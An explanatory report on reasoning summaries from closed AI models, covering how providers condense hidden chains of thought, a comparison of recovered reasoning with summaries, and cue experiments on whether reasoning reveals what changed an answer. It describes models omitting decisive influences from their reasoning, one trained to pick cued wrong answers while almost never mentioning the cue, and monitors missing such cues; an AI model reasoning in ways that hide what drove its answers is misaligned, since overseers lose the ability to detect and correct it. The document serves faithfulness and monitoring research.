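# Reasoning summaries from closed AI models as evidence of what drove an answer

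## What closed models show instead of their reasoning

A large language model is a program that continues text. It splits a request into tokens (words or pieces of words), and a neural network uses the tokens so far to compute a probability for each possible next token. The program picks one, appends it and repeats. A reasoning model is a language model trained to write out lengthy working before its answer. In that working, the model restates the problem, tries approaches, checks intermediate results and abandons what fails. Developers train models to do this largely through reinforcement learning, which rewards outputs with good results, and the gains are large. OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024), which announced the company's first reasoning model, o1, reported that o1 averaged 74% on a hard school mathematics exam, while the older GPT-4o averaged 12%.

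Many of the strongest reasoning models are closed, meaning that customers can use them only through the provider's service and the provider keeps the network's weights (its learned numbers) and internal states private. Providers usually withhold the full reasoning text too, so outsiders who want to know why a model gave a certain answer have at most a shorter version of that text to rely on.

Four things are easy to confuse. The computation inside the network is the arithmetic that produces each token. The raw reasoning is the full text the model writes before its answer, which researchers often call the chain of thought and providers call "thinking" or "thoughts". The reasoning summary is the shorter text the provider shows instead of the raw reasoning. The answer is the model's response to the customer's request.

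Given a request x, the model draws raw reasoning r with probability p(r | x) and then draws an answer y with probability p(y | x, r). A summarizer model turns r into a summary s. The answer depends on the raw reasoning because the network computes the answer's tokens from an input that includes that text. It does not depend on the summary, so the customer would have received the same answer if the provider had switched the summarizer off.

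"Why the model gave its answer" refers here to the answer's drivers, the factors whose removal or change would have changed the answer or its probability. Suppose a bank asks a model to assess a loan application and the model recommends refusal. If changing only the applicant's postcode makes the model recommend approval, and the difference holds up over repeated runs, the postcode was a driver. The definition includes probability because models pick tokens partly by chance, so the same application can get different answers on different runs. If the model recommends approval in 70 of 100 runs with one postcode and 40 of 100 with another, the postcode is a driver, even though nobody can tell whether it caused a particular refusal.

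An answer usually has several drivers, and some of them, such as the applicant's income, should affect it. A driver can also affect the answer without appearing in any text. The model could write four paragraphs about income and debt without mentioning the postcode, and still answer differently when the postcode changes.

### How a summary comes about

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, explains the process in its developer guide *Thinking*. According to the guide as of late November 2026, Claude first writes its raw reasoning, and Anthropic bills the developer for every token of it. A different model from the one the developer chose summarizes that reasoning, fast enough for the summary to appear on the screen piece by piece. Claude writes its answer from the raw reasoning and never receives the summary.

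The developer then gets a block containing the readable summary and an encrypted copy of the full reasoning, which the developer's program can store and send back but cannot read. When the conversation continues, Anthropic's server decrypts that copy so that Claude can work from its original reasoning rather than the summary.

No setting returns the raw reasoning. A developer can choose "summarized", which returns a summary, or "omitted", which returns an empty field. The default is "summarized" on models up to Claude Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6. On newer models, from Claude Opus 4.7 to the Claude 5 series, the default is "omitted", so developers see no account of the reasoning unless they change the setting. On several recent models, the service may also refuse requests for Claude to write out its internal reasoning in the answer, under a category named "reasoning_extraction".

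When Claude works as an agent, calling tools such as a file editor in sequence, some recent models write short progress notes between calls for the person watching. With the "summarized" setting, these notes are also condensed and appear in the same field as the reasoning summaries. Anthropic warns that developers cannot tell the two apart, so a reader may mistake a progress note for a summary of the model's reasoning.

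OpenAI also provides reasoning summaries only when a developer requests them. The June 2026 edition of its developer guide, *Reasoning models*, listed a "concise" and a "detailed" summarizer, with an "auto" setting that selects the most detailed one a given model supports. A developer who requests a summary may still not get one, as a reply in the forum thread *O3 model in API often omits reasoning summary despite reasoning.summary* acknowledged. By the guide's November 2026 edition, OpenAI let its models reuse reasoning from earlier turns of a conversation, but only as opaque items whose text the service does not return.

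Google offers what it calls thought summaries for its Gemini models, again on request. It charges for the full thoughts but returns only the summary. Developers can raise or lower the amount of thinking, which changes the raw text, but they can't directly control the length of the summary. Both Google and OpenAI report how many reasoning tokens the model used, so developers can estimate how much text the summary leaves out, but not its content.

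Summarizing involves editing the reasoning as well as shortening it. When OpenAI made the summaries for its o3-mini model more detailed, a spokesperson told TechCrunch that an extra step goes over the raw reasoning, removes unsafe content, simplifies complex ideas and can translate the result into the user's language (*OpenAI now reveals more of its o3-mini model's thought process*, 2025). The spokesperson said "the model" does this review, whereas OpenAI's safety report on o1 had described a "summarizer model" behind the summaries in ChatGPT. The two statements don't make clear whether o3-mini edited its own text or a second model did. Each of these edits can remove or blur a factor that mattered to the answer.

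In OpenAI's own sample of a reasoning summary, the question is "What is the capital of France?" and the answer is a six-word sentence naming Paris. The summary runs to about 75 words under the heading "Answering a simple question". The first-person text begins by describing the question as straightforward and expressing a wish to be brief. It then mentions Paris's history, art and culture, adds that "it might be nice to add just a hint of that charm", and ends with a plan to answer directly, without "any extra fluff".

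The "I" here may well be the summarizer's, even though the text reads like a transcript of someone thinking. Wording such as "the model first considered..." would remind the reader in every sentence that a summarizer wrote the text, and the first person hides that. A reader can't tell from the sample whether the raw reasoning was even as long as its summary, or whether it contained the idea about charm, which left no trace in the answer.

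Anthropic's sample is more useful in one respect, because anyone can check it. Asked for the greatest common divisor of 1071 and 462, Claude returns a summary listing the steps of Euclid's algorithm: 1071 = 2 × 462 + 147, then 462 = 3 × 147 + 21, then 147 = 7 × 21, which gives 21. Checking these steps confirms that the answer is right and that they lead to it, but not that the network followed them. For a loan recommendation, no arithmetic settles who should get the money, so what matters is whether the network reached its answer the way the summary describes.

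### From o1 to the present

OpenAI hid the raw reasoning from the start. When it released o1-preview on 12 September 2024, it published a few complete chains of thought as showcase examples and said that users would otherwise see a model-generated summary. It acknowledged that this had disadvantages and tried to offset some of them by training the model to repeat useful ideas from the reasoning in its answer. Developers who used the programming interface got less than ChatGPT users. In *Notes on OpenAI's new o1 chain-of-thought models*, Willison (2024), a software developer, complained that they paid for reasoning tokens they could not see, and called this a big step backwards for people who need to know how a model handled a complex prompt.

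Anthropic, by contrast, at first showed users the reasoning itself. *Claude's extended thinking* (2025), published on 24 February with the model Claude 3.7 Sonnet, announced that users would see the thought process "in raw form". The company hoped this would help people check answers, and it noted that its own researchers had used contradictions between a model's reasoning and its output to spot possible deception. When Anthropic's safety systems flagged part of the reasoning, however, the company returned that part in encrypted form.

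This openness lasted about three months, until Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 in May 2025 and began using an additional, smaller model to summarize longer thought processes. Anthropic's *System Card* (2025), the safety report for the two models, says that around 5% of thought processes were long enough to be summarized, and that developers who needed the full text could apply for a "Developer Mode". By that account, Claude 4 users were nearly always reading the raw text. AWS's *Differences in thinking across model versions*, a page for customers who use Claude through Amazon's cloud, says more simply that Claude 3.7 Sonnet returns full thinking output and Claude 4 models return summarized thinking. Both statements can be true if short thought processes passed through the summarizing step unchanged, but they would give customers quite different impressions of how often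 they were reading a summary.

Well-informed users lost track of how much of the visible text was raw reasoning. In an online discussion titled *Are models like Opus 4.6 doing a similar thing to o1/o3*, one participant relied on the 5% figure and took Claude's visible text to be mostly raw. Another pointed out that the system cards for Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 no longer included that wording, and suspected that Anthropic now summarized more often, perhaps always. A third thought the text appeared too quickly for a summarizer to have written it, but that inference fails because Anthropic's summaries stream too. A participant also recalled that Google had shown Gemini 2.5 Pro's raw reasoning for a time.

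As of late 2026, Anthropic's current service never shows developers the raw chain of thought. Earlier models differed, so it matters which model an older study used. Experiments on Claude 3.7 Sonnet's visible reasoning used raw reasoning. Those on Claude Opus 4 probably did too in most cases, but those on Claude 5 models through the public interface can only have used summaries.

Some raw reasoning is still public. OpenAI's gpt-oss models have open weights, so anyone can run them on their own machines. OpenAI's *How to handle the raw chain of thought in gpt-oss* explains how to return their unedited reasoning, but notes that the company's hosted models will not offer this "for the time being". Outside researchers can study open models like these directly, but to apply their findings to closed models, they have to argue that the two behave alike.

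### Why providers withhold it

OpenAI's main argument in 2024 for hiding its models' raw reasoning was about safety. Raw reasoning might let the company notice that a model is, for example, manipulating a user. But if a developer rewards reasoning that sounds polite and complies with policy, the model can learn to write acceptable reasoning without changing its behaviour, and anyone monitoring the text loses the warning. The developer should therefore avoid such training, but the reasoning may then contain things the company does not want to show its customers, so OpenAI hides it. Monitoring was a future option in 2024. OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that's good* has since named it as one of several layers in the company's safety approach.

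A provider could publish a model's raw reasoning and still leave it out of training. Anthropic came close to this with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, whose reasoning it showed to everyone and excluded from its standard character training, although participants in the discussion of Opus 4.6 believed that the reasoning of Anthropic's models from that period had still been under some training pressure. But publishing the reasoning gives a company an incentive to train on it, because customers will complain about what they read and the company will want to fix the cause. Anthropic also raised a more speculative worry, that models might come to hide some of their thoughts if they learn in training that those thoughts will be displayed. The case for hiding reasoning is stronger as a prediction about how companies and training processes behave than as a logical argument, and the prediction seems fairly plausible.

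Competition is the other large reason. OpenAI listed "competitive advantage" among its considerations without elaborating, and Willison took it to mean that OpenAI did not want other models to train on its reasoning work. A rival could send in many questions, collect the reasoning along with the answers, and train its own model to imitate both, which would teach the model more than the answers alone. A summary that skips steps is less useful for this training, but the missing steps also make it less useful to an investigator.

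Anthropic now justifies summaries as "preventing misuse" without elaborating, but in February 2025 it described two specific risks. Attackers could study the visible reasoning to devise better jailbreaks (prompts that get a model to ignore its safety rules), and the reasoning occasionally contains dangerous material even when the final answer is harmless. Raw reasoning can also be unpleasant or confusing to read. Anthropic warned users that they would find its tone detached and that it would include incorrect and half-baked thoughts.

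These are serious reasons for hiding the raw text, and a provider could hold all of them in good faith, but they don't support the idea that the summary shows what drove an answer. Providers designed the summaries to be readable, safe and quick. If a recommendation depended on something the summarizer is instructed to remove, such as a hostile remark about a group of applicants, following those instructions will remove the evidence.

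### Two gaps

Google advises developers who get an unexpected result to read the thought summary to see how Gemini "arrived at its conclusion". This is sensible advice for debugging, but the summary literally shows how Gemini reached its conclusion only if it accurately describes the model's reasoning and that reasoning drove the answer.

One is summary fidelity, which is how accurately the reasoning summary represents the raw reasoning. The raw reasoning in the loan case might contain a sentence about the postcode that the summarizer dropped, softened into "local factors", or removed as unsafe. The summarizer might also add a consideration that the raw reasoning never contained. Anthropic states that its summaries preserve the key ideas of the reasoning, but the summarizer selects which ideas count as key, and it may leave out a half-sentence that tipped the decision.

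The other is faithfulness, which is how accurately the raw reasoning represents what drove the answer. Even a perfect summary would leave this gap between the reasoning and the causes of the answer. Both companies acknowledged the problem early. OpenAI wrote in the o1 safety report that it was wary that chains of thought "may not be fully legible and faithful in the future or even now". Anthropic, while it was still showing Claude's reasoning in full, reported that models very often make decisions based on factors they don't discuss in their reasoning. VentureBeat's *Don't believe reasoning models' chains of thought, says Anthropic* quotes the company on a related doubt, whether English words can convey every nuance of why a network made a decision.

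The raw reasoning can mislead even when the answer depends on it, because the network computes the answer from the request as well as from the reasoning. The postcode can therefore affect the recommendation directly, without changing the reasoning. It can also affect the recommendation by changing how the reasoning treats something else. With one postcode the model might discuss a missed payment from three years ago at length, and with another mention the same payment only briefly. Every sentence would be true and relevant, and the recommendation would follow from them, so a reader would attribute it to the missed payment.

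The two gaps compound. Among cases in which the postcode really was a driver, let f be the share in which the raw reasoning mentions it, and k the share of those mentions that the summary keeps. If the summarizer adds no mentions of its own, the summary mentions the postcode in a share f × k of the cases. With invented figures of f = 0.5 and k = 0.8, that share is 0.4, so the summary omits the postcode in six cases out of ten. In five of those six, the raw reasoning omitted it too, so a better summarizer could recover only the other one.

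A customer who has only the summary cannot tell these cases apart. Measuring k directly requires both the reasoning and the summary, and for a closed model generally only the provider has both. Finding what drove the answer doesn't require any reasoning text. An outsider can do it by submitting the loan application with two different postcodes, enough times each, and comparing the decisions.

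## Comparisons of summaries with the reasoning they condense

In *Stealing Reasoning Traces from Proprietary LLM APIs*, Panfilov and colleagues (2026) recovered hidden reasoning from closed models through a flaw, and an appendix compares some of it with the summaries that the providers returned. The paper is mainly about security, and Panfilov and colleagues call their observations about summaries an incidental finding. No other direct comparison for closed models seems to be public, and outsiders can't repeat this one because the providers have fixed the flaw.

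The test problems came from the 2025 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a competition for strong school students with whole-number answers from 0 to 999. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol each ran once per problem. The authors kept a recovered text only if its length was within 5% of the reasoning-token count the provider reported, which left 18 texts from Opus and 15 from Sol. The two AIME papers that year had 30 problems in total, so the length check probably removed a good share of the recovered texts. The authors used a language model and a coding agent to flag suspicious cases, then read all 33 pairs of summary and reasoning themselves.

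On programming problems from the competition site Codeforces, the reasoning of Claude models was about five times as long as the summary. But in one of the mathematics pairs that the paper prints, about a rectangle inside a circle, the summary is nearly as long as the reasoning and follows it almost line by line. A summary that long leaves little out, so the mathematics pairs may make summaries look more accurate than they are on longer tasks.

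### What changed between reasoning and summary

In 9 of the 18 Opus texts, the reasoning states the answer before deriving it, most likely because the problem, or at least its answer, appeared in Opus's training data. If Opus recalled the answer, the algebra that follows may have contributed little to it. The summaries usually preserved this sign of possible recall, also giving the answer first in 8 of the 9 cases.

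In the remaining case, the rectangle problem, contestants must write the area of a rectangle inside a circle of radius 6 as a fraction m/n in lowest terms and give m + n. The recovered reasoning opens with the answer, 293, followed by "Let me verify by computing". It then sets up coordinates, finds an area of 288/5, and adds 288 and 5 to get 293. The summary contains the same coordinates and equations, but has "Let me set up coordinates" in place of the sentence about verifying. A reader of the summary could take the calculation for the source of the answer, although Opus had introduced it as a check on a number it already had.

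Panfilov and colleagues treat this pair as the exception to the other eight. But its summary also opens with 293, so all nine summaries match the reasoning on whether the answer came first. An alert reader of the rectangle summary would still wonder where 293 came from.

Another Opus pair concerns the area of a region in three-dimensional space. Contestants must write the area as a√b and give a + b. The recovered reasoning again starts with the answer, 510, followed by an attempt to recall the matching area. The first guess is 225√3/2, with a question mark, which is then dropped and replaced by a proper calculation. The region is a triangle with an area of 507√3, and 507 + 3 is 510. The summary includes this calculation, but a few sentences earlier it also gives the region's area as 225, with no sign that this was an abandoned guess.

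According to the paper, someone with only the summary cannot tell the discarded value from a derived one. This claim seems a little too strong for this example, because the two areas contradict each other and anyone can redo the geometry. The claim would hold for a subject where nothing later in the text conflicts with the guess and the reader has no calculation to repeat.

The worst summary in the appendix is from GPT-5.6 Sol. In the problem, the letters A to L are grouped at random into six pairs. Each pair is written in alphabetical order as a two-letter word, and the words are listed alphabetically. The task is to find the probability that the last word contains G. In the recovered reasoning, the model works through the cases, counts 1,920 favourable pairings out of 10,395, simplifies the fraction to 128/693, and adds the two numbers to get 821. It also rechecks parts of the count and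 ends with a few notes on how to present the answer.

The summary covers only those closing notes and includes none of the numbers. Under the heading "Formulating steps", it describes the user's request for a step-by-step approach as a great way to clarify things, gives a plan to list two-letter words in alphabetical order, and ends with "Let's dive into this task!", although Sol had already solved the problem. It also seems to garble the notes it covers. In the recovered notes, "unique first" appears to mean that the six words all begin with different letters, so the first letter determines their order. The summary turns this into a plan for "focusing on unique words first".

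Panfilov and colleagues think such errors are to be expected when a less capable model summarizes the reasoning of a more capable one. The two texts also differ in style. Sol's recovered reasoning consists largely of clipped fragments such as "Need answer with boxed", while the summary uses full, friendly sentences. Panfilov and colleagues object that summaries can make illegible reasoning look orderly. A customer who reads only the summary can't tell that the original was hard to follow, and that difficulty might itself be a reason to trust it less.

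### Which errors would hide a driver

The paper's clearest example of a summary leaving something out is in its main text. Opus had to find the smallest possible sum of the distances from a point to the five corners of a given pentagon. In the recovered reasoning, it calls this a known AIME problem and immediately gives the correct answer, 60. It then struggles to recall the details, at one point placing the problem in the 2019 exam. The summary, as printed, starts with the law of cosines and doesn't mention the recollection. Someone reading it would conclude that Opus was working the problem out from the beginning.

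An omission like this is the most serious error for anyone trying to find what drove an answer, because nothing in the summary shows that anything is missing. Suppose the raw reasoning on a loan application contains the sentence "this postcode has a high default rate" among several paragraphs about income and debt. If the summarizer drops that sentence, the summary is still a complete and sensible argument for refusal.

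A summary that keeps every fact can still mislead nearly as much if it changes the role of a step. The raw reasoning might read "The postcode points to refusal. Let me check whether the finances support that." If the summary mentions the postcode and then says "Let me look at the finances", the reader will probably take the finances as the reason for the refusal and the postcode as background. The rectangle example shows that changing one phrase is enough to do this.

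Omitting a hedge is more likely to make the reader think something drove the answer when it didn't. For example, the model's reasoning might raise the possibility that the applicant defaulted on an earlier loan, then drop it after finding no evidence. If the summary reads "the applicant defaulted on an earlier loan", it gives the reader a strong reason for refusal that the model had dropped, and an investigator could spend a long time on it.

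Partial coverage loses the most text, but Sol's summary of the letter problem contains so little that few people would mistake it for an explanation. Partial coverage is more misleading when the covered part contains an argument. A model might consider the postcode early on, decide to refuse, and spend its last paragraphs refining a justification based on income. A summary of only those paragraphs would read like the whole case for refusal.

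### How common the errors are

Panfilov and colleagues write that they came across a "considerable number" of unfaithful summaries, meaning summaries with low fidelity. The pairs they counted don't establish that the number was considerable. Apart from the figures on advance answers, the appendix describes a few faulty pairs without giving a total, and it gives no error count for the 15 Sol summaries.

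The pentagon example is almost certainly not one of the 18 Opus pairs that were counted. Its reasoning gave the answer first and its summary did not, but the only counted pair like that is the rectangle problem. Perhaps the recovered text for the pentagon missed the 5% limit or came from a different run; the paper doesn't say. Either way, the most convincing omission comes from a wider reading of summaries. "Considerable" may be a fair description of what that reading found, but no rate can be calculated because the paper doesn't report how many summaries were read or how many were bad.

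The reassuring figure of 8 in 9 is weak evidence too, because with nine cases the 95% confidence interval for the true share runs from about 52% to nearly 100%. An answer on the first line is also about the easiest thing for a summarizer to keep, so we can't infer much from the figure about whether a summary would keep a passing remark in the middle of a long text.

The recovered reasoning could not be checked against an original, and matching the token count only shows that the text has about the right length. A recovered text could pass this check with some of its phrases wrong, and the rectangle example depends on a single phrase. However, the number 225 appears in both the recovered reasoning on the triangle and the provider's summary, and an invented reconstruction would be unlikely to contain the same wrong number. This supports the general accuracy of that text, though not every word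 of it.

The subject matter limits the comparison more than any of this. Competition mathematics problems involve no applicant whom bias could harm, and no unsafe content for a summarizer to soften or remove. A participant in *Are models like Opus 4.6 doing a similar thing to o1/o3* vaguely recalled a summarizer refusing to summarize some objectionable reasoning, and asked others for help finding the case. This is only an anecdote, but summaries would probably lose the most on this kind of content, and none of the 33 pairs contain it.

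### Tests on open-weight models

Researchers can study summarization without a security flaw by having one model summarize the visible reasoning of an open-weight model and measuring what is lost. They could take cases where the raw reasoning mentions a suspicious factor and count how many summaries still mention it. They could also give a monitor (a person or model that reads reasoning to detect bad behaviour) the full text in some cases and the summary in others, and compare how often it catches the problem.

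Nobody seems to have published such a test. *Hallucination Across the Reasoning Lifecycle* (Yu, Li and colleagues, 2026) surveys 312 papers and company reports available by 30 August 2026. It lists comparing different views of the same run, with steps shown, summarized or hidden, as part of a benchmark the field still lacks. The survey is selective, so it could have missed a study, but this sort of work was within its scope.

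The survey works through one example. A model had to find the remainder when 1024 × 1047 × 1050 × 1053 is divided by 33, and it answered 27 instead of 3. In the full reasoning, one step gives the remainder of 1024 as 29 when it is 1, and later steps reuse the mistake. Yu and colleagues then imagine a summary that mentions only modular arithmetic and the result, 27. A reader of that summary could still redo the calculation and reject the answer, but couldn't find the step that caused the error. No provider wrote this summary, so the example shows what readers would lose if a summary left out the faulty step, but not how often that happens.

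A few experiments come close to the missing test. In *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) summarized visible reasoning, but they measured whether people could tell right answers from wrong ones. The open-weight model DeepSeek R1 answered hard questions from an Indian engineering entrance exam, and OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini summarized R1's reasoning. The participants were high-school graduates who knew the basics but mostly couldn't solve the problems themselves. Each judged eight answers, four of them wrong, and earned a bonus for every correct judgment. Those who saw the full reasoning were right 60.4% of the time, those who saw the summary 56.2%, and those who saw only the answer 53.8%.

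We would expect this order if summaries lose useful information, but the study is too small to show that they do. Each group had 25 people, or about 200 judgments, and a gap of four points between groups could easily be chance. The gains also came from people accepting right answers more often. The reported figures imply that they rejected about 45% of the wrong answers when they had the full reasoning, 48% with the summary and 47% with the answer alone. If the full reasoning barely helped these readers find errors, we can't learn much from their results about what the summaries lost.

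*Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?* (2026) compared several ways of presenting a model's reasoning and found that simple step-by-step text helped people detect and locate errors better than the presentations they preferred. A provider that tunes its summaries to customers' preferences could therefore make them less useful for checking without receiving any complaints.

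*Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) measured how much a monitor misses if it reads the answer instead of the raw reasoning. The experiment gave open-weight models misleading hints and checked whether the reasoning and the answer acknowledged the hints' influence. A monitor reading only the answers would have missed 55.4% of the cases in which the raw reasoning acknowledged the hint, and more than 90% for two of the models, one of them OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b. The answer acknowledged a hint that the reasoning had not in only 0.5% of cases.

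A summary should keep more of the reasoning than an answer does, because a summarizer's job is to report that reasoning. The 55.4% figure is best read as a warning about how much can be lost between the hidden text and the text a customer sees.

*Silence Is Endorsement* (2026), a study of chains of AI agents, comes closest to testing monitors that read summaries. Before text reached the monitors, it passed through a summarizer and a second model that compressed it for storage. The study tracked wording that marked whether a claim had been verified. With a small summarizer (Qwen2.5-1.5B), 59% of this wording survived, and with a larger one (Llama-3.1-8B), 98% did. But the monitors' rate of risky approvals fell by only about 10 percentage points, to between 42% and 48%, and even that drop is uncertain because the confidence intervals overlap. When the monitors could see the marking directly,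 the rate was between 0% and 4%.

The larger summarizer often stated the claim confidently in the main clause and moved the caveat to the end of the sentence. A summary can therefore keep a hedge word for word and still weaken its effect on the reader. A fidelity test that checks whether certain words survive would have given this summarizer a nearly perfect score. The result doesn't carry over directly to reasoning summaries, because the texts were different and the second model may have caused some of the damage. But it suggests that a good test should examine readers' decisions as well as the wording.

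### Studies that already rely on summaries

Some research on closed models has had to proceed without any of these measurements. *hint based cot faithfulness evals still mostly work on*, a post from the AI safety group Redwood Research, tested whether thirty models acknowledge a cue, a hint that experimenters add to a prompt to see whether it changes the answer. Only summaries were available for the newest Claude models and all the GPT and Gemini models. According to the post, scores from summaries are not directly comparable with scores from raw reasoning. Its comparison of a model's behaviour under correct and incorrect hints relies on the assumption that the summaries are mostly accurate.

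That assumption is fairly safe when both sides of a comparison come from the same model, as long as the summarizer omits about as much on each side, but it is riskier across models. The post reports that GPT-5 acknowledged the hints it followed fairly often and that the newest GPT-5.6 models rarely did. That difference may reflect a change in the models, the summaries, or both. If many of Sol's summaries cover only the end of the reasoning, as in the letter problem, acknowledgments would be missing from the summaries even if Sol still wrote them. The model that scored the texts also read the visible answers, which could make up for some of these losses but probably not most.

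Small changes of wording could also affect the scores. Under the post's scoring rules, a model gets no credit if it reaches its answer independently and uses the hint only as a final check. A summarizer could therefore change the verdict by describing a check as a derivation, or the reverse, even if it kept every mention of the hint.

The providers hold both the raw reasoning and the summaries, so they could settle much of this. Anthropic says its summaries keep the key ideas but gives no figure to support this, and its 5% figure for Claude 4 concerns how often the summarizer ran, not how accurate it was. A useful test would take runs in which the raw reasoning mentions a given factor and count how many summaries keep the mention, how many keep its role in the argument, and how many introduce a factor that the reasoning never contained. It would also need separate figures for different kinds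 of content, since a summarizer that preserves nearly every equation might still drop remarks about an applicant's neighbourhood.

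## Experiments on whether raw reasoning reveals what changed an answer

A summary can relay what drove an answer only if the raw reasoning mentions it. To find out how often it does, researchers need cases where they already know what drove the answer. Ordinary requests rarely provide these, so researchers create them by adding something to the prompt that changes the answer.

### Planting a cue

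For example, an experimenter might ask a model a four-option multiple-choice question and get the answer B. The experimenter then repeats the question with an added cue, such as a sentence saying that a Stanford professor thinks the answer is C. If the model still answers B, there is no evidence that the cue had an effect, and the experimenter drops the case. If the model now answers C, the cue probably changed the answer, and the experimenter checks whether the raw reasoning mentions the professor's opinion. The mention rate is the share of these switched cases in which the raw reasoning mentions the cue.

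The best-known version is *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), in which Chen and colleagues at Anthropic used six kinds of cue. In one, the user suggests an answer. In another, the conversation makes it look as if the model had already given one. A third marks one option with a black square, and a fourth puts an answer key in tags that look like the question's metadata. The last two, which look more like cheating, are leaked grading code that reveals the expected letter and a message telling the model that it has gained unauthorized access to the answer.

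Some answers would have changed by chance even without a cue, so Chen and colleagues correct their score for this. Suppose each question has n options, s answers move to the cued option, and o move to some other option. If the reasoning mentions the cue in m of the s cases, the uncorrected mention rate is m/s.

The correction assumes, as *hint based cot faithfulness evals still mostly work on* explains, that switches unrelated to the cue land evenly across the options. The original answer and the cued option account for two of the n options. Each of the other n − 2 therefore received about o/(n − 2) chance switches, and the cued option should have received about as many. Taking those out of the denominator gives:

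corrected mention rate = m / (s − o/(n − 2))

Suppose the experimenter asks 100 four-option questions. After the cue, 48 answers stay the same, 40 move to the cued option and 12 move to the other two options. Those two options gain an average of 6 answers each, so about 6 of the 40 switches to the cued option were probably chance as well. If the reasoning mentions the cue in 17 of those 40 switches, the uncorrected rate is 17/40, or 42.5%, and the corrected rate is 17/34, or 50%.

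The even-spread assumption fails when the cue points to the correct answer. The experimenter can use such a cue only on questions that the model first got wrong, and a model that tries again will sometimes get them right without the cue. In the Redwood Research post, Claude Sonnet 4.5 answered about 15% of such questions correctly when asked again without a cue, and Claude Opus 4.1 about 31%. These chance switches land on the cued option more often than the formula assumes, so it removes too few of them and the mention rate comes out too low. Cues that point to a wrong answer don't have this problem.

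### The results up to 2025

Turpin and colleagues introduced the design in 2023, before reasoning models existed, using models prompted to write out their steps. According to *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026), the cues included suggestions attributed to authority figures and worked examples whose answers followed a positional pattern. The cues systematically shifted the models' answers, but the written steps never mentioned them. Turpin and colleagues also tested questions that invite social stereotypes, and the models gave stereotyped answers and justified them without mentioning the stereotype. A stereotype is much closer to the postcode in the loan case than a professor's opinion is.

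This design leaves the reasoning unedited. A critique of this literature, *the case for CoT unfaithfulness is overstated*, points out that Turpin and colleagues compared sets of similar cases that differed in one biasing feature. The feature affected the answers but appeared in none of the reasoning texts, so the texts were roughly the same with and without it. This rules out the simple picture in which the question affects the answer only through what the reasoning openly states.

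Chen and colleagues ran the test on two reasoning models whose raw reasoning was visible, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and the open-weight DeepSeek R1. On average across the six cues, Claude mentioned the cue 25% of the time and R1 39%. For the group of cues that included unauthorized access, Claude mentioned the cue 41% of the time and R1 19%. The reasoning that left out the cue was on average substantially longer than the reasoning that mentioned it, so brevity doesn't explain the omissions.

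Mentions were rarer on harder questions. The questions came from MMLU, a collection of exam questions in 57 subjects, and GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. Claude's mention rate was 44% lower in relative terms on GPQA than on MMLU, and R1's was 32% lower.

Anthropic also tested whether training could raise the mention rate. It rewarded an earlier version of Claude 3.7 Sonnet for correct answers to difficult mathematics and coding problems, on the theory that a model would reveal more in its reasoning if it relied on that reasoning more. The mention rate at first rose by a relative 63% on MMLU and 41% on GPQA, but it levelled off at 28% and 20%, even with much more training.

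A harsher test rewarded the model for choosing wrong answers that a cue pointed to. The model learned to choose them on more than 99% of prompts, but in over half of the test settings it mentioned the cue less than 2% of the time. In Anthropic's example, a question asks which of four things increases cancer risk, and a cue points to fish, which is wrong. The model writes a long argument for fish without mentioning the cue, so a reader would be misled about why it chose that answer.

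*Are DeepSeek R1 and Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?* (Chua and Evans, 2025) reported more encouraging figures. When a cue about a Stanford professor's opinion changed a model's answer on MMLU questions, R1 described the cue's influence 59% of the time, compared with 7% for the DeepSeek model without reasoning training. Across seven types of cue, the three reasoning models tested described the influence much more reliably than any of the ordinary models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Chua and Evans reported that this advantage remained after they accounted for false positives.

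Chua and Evans suspect that the difference comes from training. Developers often train ordinary chat models with a reward model, a second network that scores whole responses by how much people would like them. Chua and Evans found some evidence that this makes models less likely to mention the cues that influenced their answers. They suggest that rewards based on fixed rules, such as whether the answer is correct, leave the reasoning more accurate about those influences. This fits the initial gains in Anthropic's training experiment, although those gains soon stopped.

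### Measuring newer models, and R1 again

Young tested 12 open-weight reasoning models from nine families on 498 questions from MMLU and GPQA, using six kinds of cue that all pointed to wrong answers. The cues changed the answer in 10,276 cases, and the models mentioned the cue in 69.7% of these. The rate ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. Model size explained little of the variation. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, which uses only about 5 billion parameters for each token, came second with 84.9%.

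Mention rates also varied by type of cue. Models mentioned unauthorized access in 79.4% of cases and the grading system in 77.7%, but the professor's opinion in only 53.9% and their own supposed earlier answer in 35.5%. Even gpt-oss-120b mentioned the earlier answer only 16.7% of the time. Because a model can mention one influence often and another rarely, its overall mention rate is a poor guide to how often it mentions any particular influence.

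R1's rate in Young's study was 74.8%, nearly twice what Chen and colleagues had found for a model of the same name. Young's suggested explanations are that his cues were more explicit, that the hosted model may have changed since, and that his judge had a looser standard for what counted as a mention. His unauthorized-access cue, for example, told the model to use the information, while the original left that choice to the model. Young didn't correct for chance switching, but doing so would have raised his figure and widened the gap.

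The judge is probably a large part of the explanation. In nearly all these studies, another language model reads the reasoning and decides whether it mentions the cue, and judges can disagree widely about the same text. Young scored his cases in two ways. He first had Claude Sonnet 4 judge whether the reasoning depended on the cue, which gave the overall figure of 69.7%. The second method searched for telltale words, then passed only the unclear cases to a panel of three models, and gave 82.6%. For the professor cue, the figures were 53.9% and 97.3%, so the reasoning nearly always mentioned the professor but often gave other grounds for the answer.

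The Redwood post failed to reproduce Chen and colleagues' R1 results. In its runs, R1 followed wrong cues much less often than they had reported, for reasons that remain unclear in the post, and mentioned them much more often. The rate of mentions was well above the published one when Claude Opus 4.8 was the judge, but close to it when the judge was Claude 3 Opus, a model from the period of the original study. Nobody has a set of correct labels to show which judge is right. These scores are best used to compare models or cues within one study, and a figure such as 25% or 39% shouldn't be treated as a property of the model.

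All thirty models tested in the Redwood post followed the cues. The post disputes Anthropic's report, in its safety documents for Claude Opus 4, Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5, that recent models followed the cues too rarely for the results to mean much. Newer Claude models did follow cues less often than older ones, but Claude Fable 5 followed wrong cues more often than any other Claude model in the comparison. Cues pointing to the correct answer swayed the models more than cues pointing to a wrong one.

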